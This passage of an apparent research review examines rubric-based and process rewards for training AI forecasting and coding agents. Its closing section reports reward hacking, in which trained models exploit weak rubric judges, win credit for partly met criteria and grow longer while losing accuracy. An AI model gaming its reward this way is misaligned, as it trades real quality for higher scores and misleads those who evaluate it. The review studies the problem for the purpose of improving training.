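| 1 × length − 3 × overconfidence | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both rows use the same codes, but changing the weights reverses the ranking. If the true chance is 15%, the cautious forecast has the better expected Brier score by about 0.02.

A grader who gives one overall mark also weighs length against overconfidence, but nobody can see or correct the weights. A rubric makes the weights visible, though its designers usually choose them by judgment or count every criterion equally.

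### Fitted weights and untested ones

Weighting criteria equally can produce absurd results when they differ in importance. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. The wrong answer scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing, which together count for more than being correct.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric's weights as a testable claim and compares them with a panel's view of which criteria are essential. This comparison would catch the friendly closing, but only outcomes can reveal a mistake that the panel shares, such as the tournament raters' preference for length.

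Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and responses that don't. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to rationales that cite a source and 0.1 to those that don't, but 0.6 to rationales with a suitable comparison class and 0.4 to those without one. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so with equal weights, citing a source counts four times as much as having a suitable comparison class.

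Rescaling the scores to make the gaps equal made the rankings worse. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. This happened partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each response met, not by any later outcome. Still, their result suggests that weights should reflect how well a particular judge can score each criterion. Fitting the weights to outcomes would do this, since a criterion that the judge scores badly will predict little and get a low weight. The weights might then need refitting for a different judge.

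The clearest comparison of fitted and unfitted weights comes from *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that fix bugs in real software. GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier attempts that had passed or failed the tests, then wrote weighted criteria for each task. It tended to give too much weight to secondary behavior and too little to the main cause of failure. Fitting the weights to the test results raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 66.4% to 72.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The 3,410 pairs in this check were not used in the fitting, but they came from the same attempts as the pairs that were, so entirely new attempts would have been a harder test.

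Yao and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model using these rules as the only reward, applied to the first 40 turns of each attempt. The model fixed 51.6% of new bugs, compared with 49.7% for a version trained on actual test results and 44.5% before training. The comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs, so it is safest to treat the two methods as about equal. This is good evidence that a rule fitted to outcomes can replace them as the reward during training. But each task had its own rule, which was possible because an agent can attempt the same bug many times. An election happens only once, so a rule for grading forecasts has to be fitted across many different questions.

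### A rubric that never sees the outcome

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecasting model on process grades alone. Their model, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, searches the web and decides when to pause and summarize its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and next steps. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the summary. Each segment of work between summaries gets its own grade.

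The judge, GLM-5.2, sees the segment but not the outcome, and scores it on five dimensions that form the name SEIPH:

- Search: whether the model looks for information that could change the forecast, and stops when results become repetitive.
- Evidence: whether sources are reliable, current and independent.
- Inference: whether the model separates facts from assumptions and considers other scenarios.
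- Probability: whether the numbers follow from the evidence and change by a reasonable amount.
- History: whether the summary preserves uncertainty and conflicting evidence without inventing anything.

Each dimension has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The rubric score U is the total divided by 30, and the reward is:

reward = U if the segment has no critical violation, and −1 if it has one

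Critical violations include invented facts, invalid probabilities and using a result that has already become known.

The rubric rewards both base rates and causal stories. One Probability criterion gives credit for starting from a base rate, a market price or a breakdown into scenarios. One Inference criterion requires an explanation of how present evidence could cause the outcome, and marks down a forecast that simply carries over a similar past result. Each criterion is worth at most 2 points out of 30, so a model that gives no basis for its probability loses only a fifteenth of the maximum reward, the same as a model that gives no causal explanation. Chai and colleagues gave every dimension a weight of 0.2 and did not fit the weights to outcomes. Equal weights often predict well when a higher score on each item goes with a better result, but no test had established that this was true of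 these items.

They first trained the model on examples of the summarizing method, then trained it with the rubric reward on 680 questions. They used GRPO and PPO, a related method that compares each reward with a second network's prediction of it. They also applied the rubric to the untrained model in a setup without summaries and gave each attempt a single grade. The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from the prediction market Polymarket. Two of the Polymarket scores are calculated from the model's reported margin against the market.

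| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket | Polymarket accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain setup, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| Plain setup, rubric with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 | 65.1% |
| Plain setup, rubric with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 | 73.8% |
| Summaries, trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Summaries, rubric with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| Summaries, rubric with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |
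| Market prices | | 0.134 | 81.7% |

The drop in score from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench is the strongest evidence so far that rewarding process can make forecasts more accurate. The trained model also did better on Polymarket than its judge, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174 in the plain setup, so it probably did more than copy the judge's forecasts.

### How much can the rubric take credit for?

Rubric training improved seven of the eight Brier scores in the table, though sometimes only slightly. The exception is PPO in the plain setup on Polymarket, where the number of correct predictions fell from 88 to 82 out of 126. Chance could explain that drop, and it could also explain some of the improvements. If the per-question difference between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.017 on ForecastBench and 0.022 on Polymarket.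 The ForecastBench gain of 0.041 is then about two and a half standard errors, and the Polymarket gain of 0.015 is less than one. Most of the improvement on Polymarket came from the summaries and the training examples, before the model received any rubric reward.

The model may also have learned to use other people's forecasts. The rubric gives credit for starting from market prices, and the model could find them online. In one case, the GRPO version first put the chance that "Leprechaun" would be spoken in a television episode at 4%, because the word is uncommon. It raised this to 95% after reading that a central character was half-leprechaun and finding a high market price, which it explicitly used. Using a market price is sensible, but it can improve forecasts without improving the model's own inference. Chai and colleagues don't report whether the model looked up prices more often after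 training.

The same rubric also had different effects on how the two versions used evidence. On ForecastBench, the PPO version's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at its first summary to 0.160 at its last. The GRPO version's score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183, while its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%.

Chai and colleagues justify process rewards partly by arguing that outcome rewards are slow and noisy, but they don't report results for a version of the model trained on outcomes. Their result therefore shows that training with the rubric can improve the model, but it doesn't show that the rubric works better than an outcome reward.

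They prove that an ideal rubric, which grades each segment by how much it changes the expected final reward, can push the model in the same average direction as the final outcome, with less noise. For example, a segment that improves the forecast's expected Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16 should receive 0.04. SEIPH's grades are instead averages of marks, and a careful segment that leaves the forecast unchanged can still receive nearly full marks. They also prove that a rubric with small enough errors keeps the advantage, but they do not measure how large SEIPH's errors are.

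The training questions resolved after training, so researchers could directly check how strongly the rubric score correlates with the Brier score and which of the 15 criteria contribute to that correlation. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20 requires about 194 independent forecasts, so 680 questions should be enough for the total score. Estimating 15 separate weights precisely would take more questions.

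### Sound reasoning and correct forecasts

Before training their model, Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts by leading agents to answer 30 Polymarket questions. They verified errors in the agents' process by hand, such as overstated evidence. The agents predicted the correct outcome about as often in attempts with an error as in attempts without one. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning.

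Luck can decide whether a single forecast is right, but it should average out over many. If the errors made forecasts worse, attempts that contained them should have been right less often. Perhaps the errors matter little, in which case rewarding a model for avoiding them would not improve accuracy much. The sample may also be too small to tell. If half of the attempts contained an error and 70% were correct overall, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.5 percentage points, and more in practice because several attempts shared each question. Counting correct predictions also misses errors of degree. An unsupported jump from 60% to 95% can make a Brier score much worse without changing which outcome the model favors.

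*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found some connection between sound reasoning and correct forecasts. It tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, on questions about past events and let them search only articles published before a set date. In some setups the model also had to draw a causal graph of dated events, with arrows showing how one led to another.

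After each event, a language model used later articles to draw a reference graph of what had led to the outcome. Chi and colleagues measured how many of the graph's five most important events the forecaster had included, and what share of the forecaster's sources were also used for the graph. The table covers 525 forecasts in each setup, excluding questions whose answers might have been in a model's training data.

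| Setup | Accuracy | Key events found (correct, incorrect forecasts) | Relevant sources (correct, incorrect forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% | | |
| Memory and causal graph | 56.6% | 5.1%, 4.7% | |
| Search | 68.8% | | 63.7%, 61.5% |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 10.8%, 8.0% | 62.6%, 48.0% |

When models both searched and drew a graph, correct forecasts relied on noticeably more relevant sources than incorrect ones, but the differences in the other setups were small. Average accuracy was lower when models drew the graph, whether or not they could search. These drops may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that spelling out a causal story improves a forecast. Chi and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble turning the causes they identified into a probability.

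Hindsight may account for part of the link with correct forecasts. The reference graph is a causal story generated by a model with access to the outcome, and a forecaster who expected that outcome would naturally list more of the events that led to it. Human reviewers also rejected 23% of the 492 reference events they checked because of factual errors. A forecast based entirely on a good base rate would include no key events, so it would get no credit for reasoning on this measure, however accurate it was.

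### Combining process and outcome rewards

Several methods from 2026 reward both the process and the result. The simplest is a weighted average, which *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) applies to mathematics with process weights λ of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

reward = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

Giving the process and outcome rewards equal weight may not balance them. Suppose the process reward is a SEIPH score and the outcome reward is the negative Brier score. Earning full marks instead of none on one criterion raises the process reward by 0.067, while forecasting 20% for an event with a 10% chance lowers the expected outcome reward by only 0.01. With λ at 0.5, fully meeting that criterion raises the combined reward almost seven times as much as correcting the forecast. The two effects are equal when λ is about 0.13, so a developer who wants accuracy to dominate may have to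 give the process reward a very small weight or rescale the scores.

*EnGRICH* (2026) instead trains a grader to choose the better of two responses and explain why, and gives the explanation a process reward only if the choice is correct. The stated reason is that rewarding good explanations of wrong choices could separate process from outcome and encourage the model to exploit the reward. In forecasting, this condition would bring back the noise that process rewards were meant to avoid, because a well-supported forecast of 30% would lose its process credit in the three cases out of ten where the event happened.

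Another option is to show the judge the answer. In *Orchard* (2026), a judge grades how carefully a programming agent tests its own work, to distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one. *Orchard* gives the judge the official tests and the correct fix when they are available, because the judge's grades are unreliable without them. A judge of forecasts has no equivalent, since learning that a government fell doesn't reveal whether 15% was a good estimate of the probability.

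### When models learn the rubric

Like other imperfect rewards, a rule that predicts accuracy well in existing forecasts may stop doing so once a model trains on it. For example, a penalty for overconfident language may teach a model to stop writing "definitely" while still giving forecasts as extreme as 1%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges wrongly credited a model's answers to medical and scientific questions during training. They trained a small model on rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger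 judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to accept a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. A judge could make the same mistake with a criterion that requires both a base rate and a suitable comparison class if it accepted any percentage.

A better judge can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they judged without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but less concise and less factually correct. In medical consultations, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training raised coverage by five points while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of a rubric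 score can fall systematically while the total rises.

Judgments made without a rubric are overall impressions, so they have the weaknesses of any plausibility grade. They suggest that quality fell but can't establish it as outcomes could. Chai and colleagues' rubric may have held up better, since their models' Brier scores mostly improved. However, the responses grew 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, even though the judge was instructed not to reward length.

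Developers can monitor a rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model's responses to unfamiliar tasks every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. For forecasts, developers could replace the stronger judge with resolved questions and check whether higher rubric scores still go with better Brier scores. If the link weakens, they could refit the rubric's weights to the most recently resolved forecasts, much as Ohlin updated the Illinois parole tables every year. This would work for events that resolve within weeks but would be too slow for those that take years.

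The weights may also need refitting for each new model. Yao and colleagues had models grade unfinished attempts using lessons drawn from past grading mistakes, then swapped the lessons between two models on 100 programming tasks. Lessons from the stronger model's attempts raised the weaker model's success rate by one or two percentage points, but the stronger model's rate fell by five to seven points when it used lessons from the weaker model's attempts.
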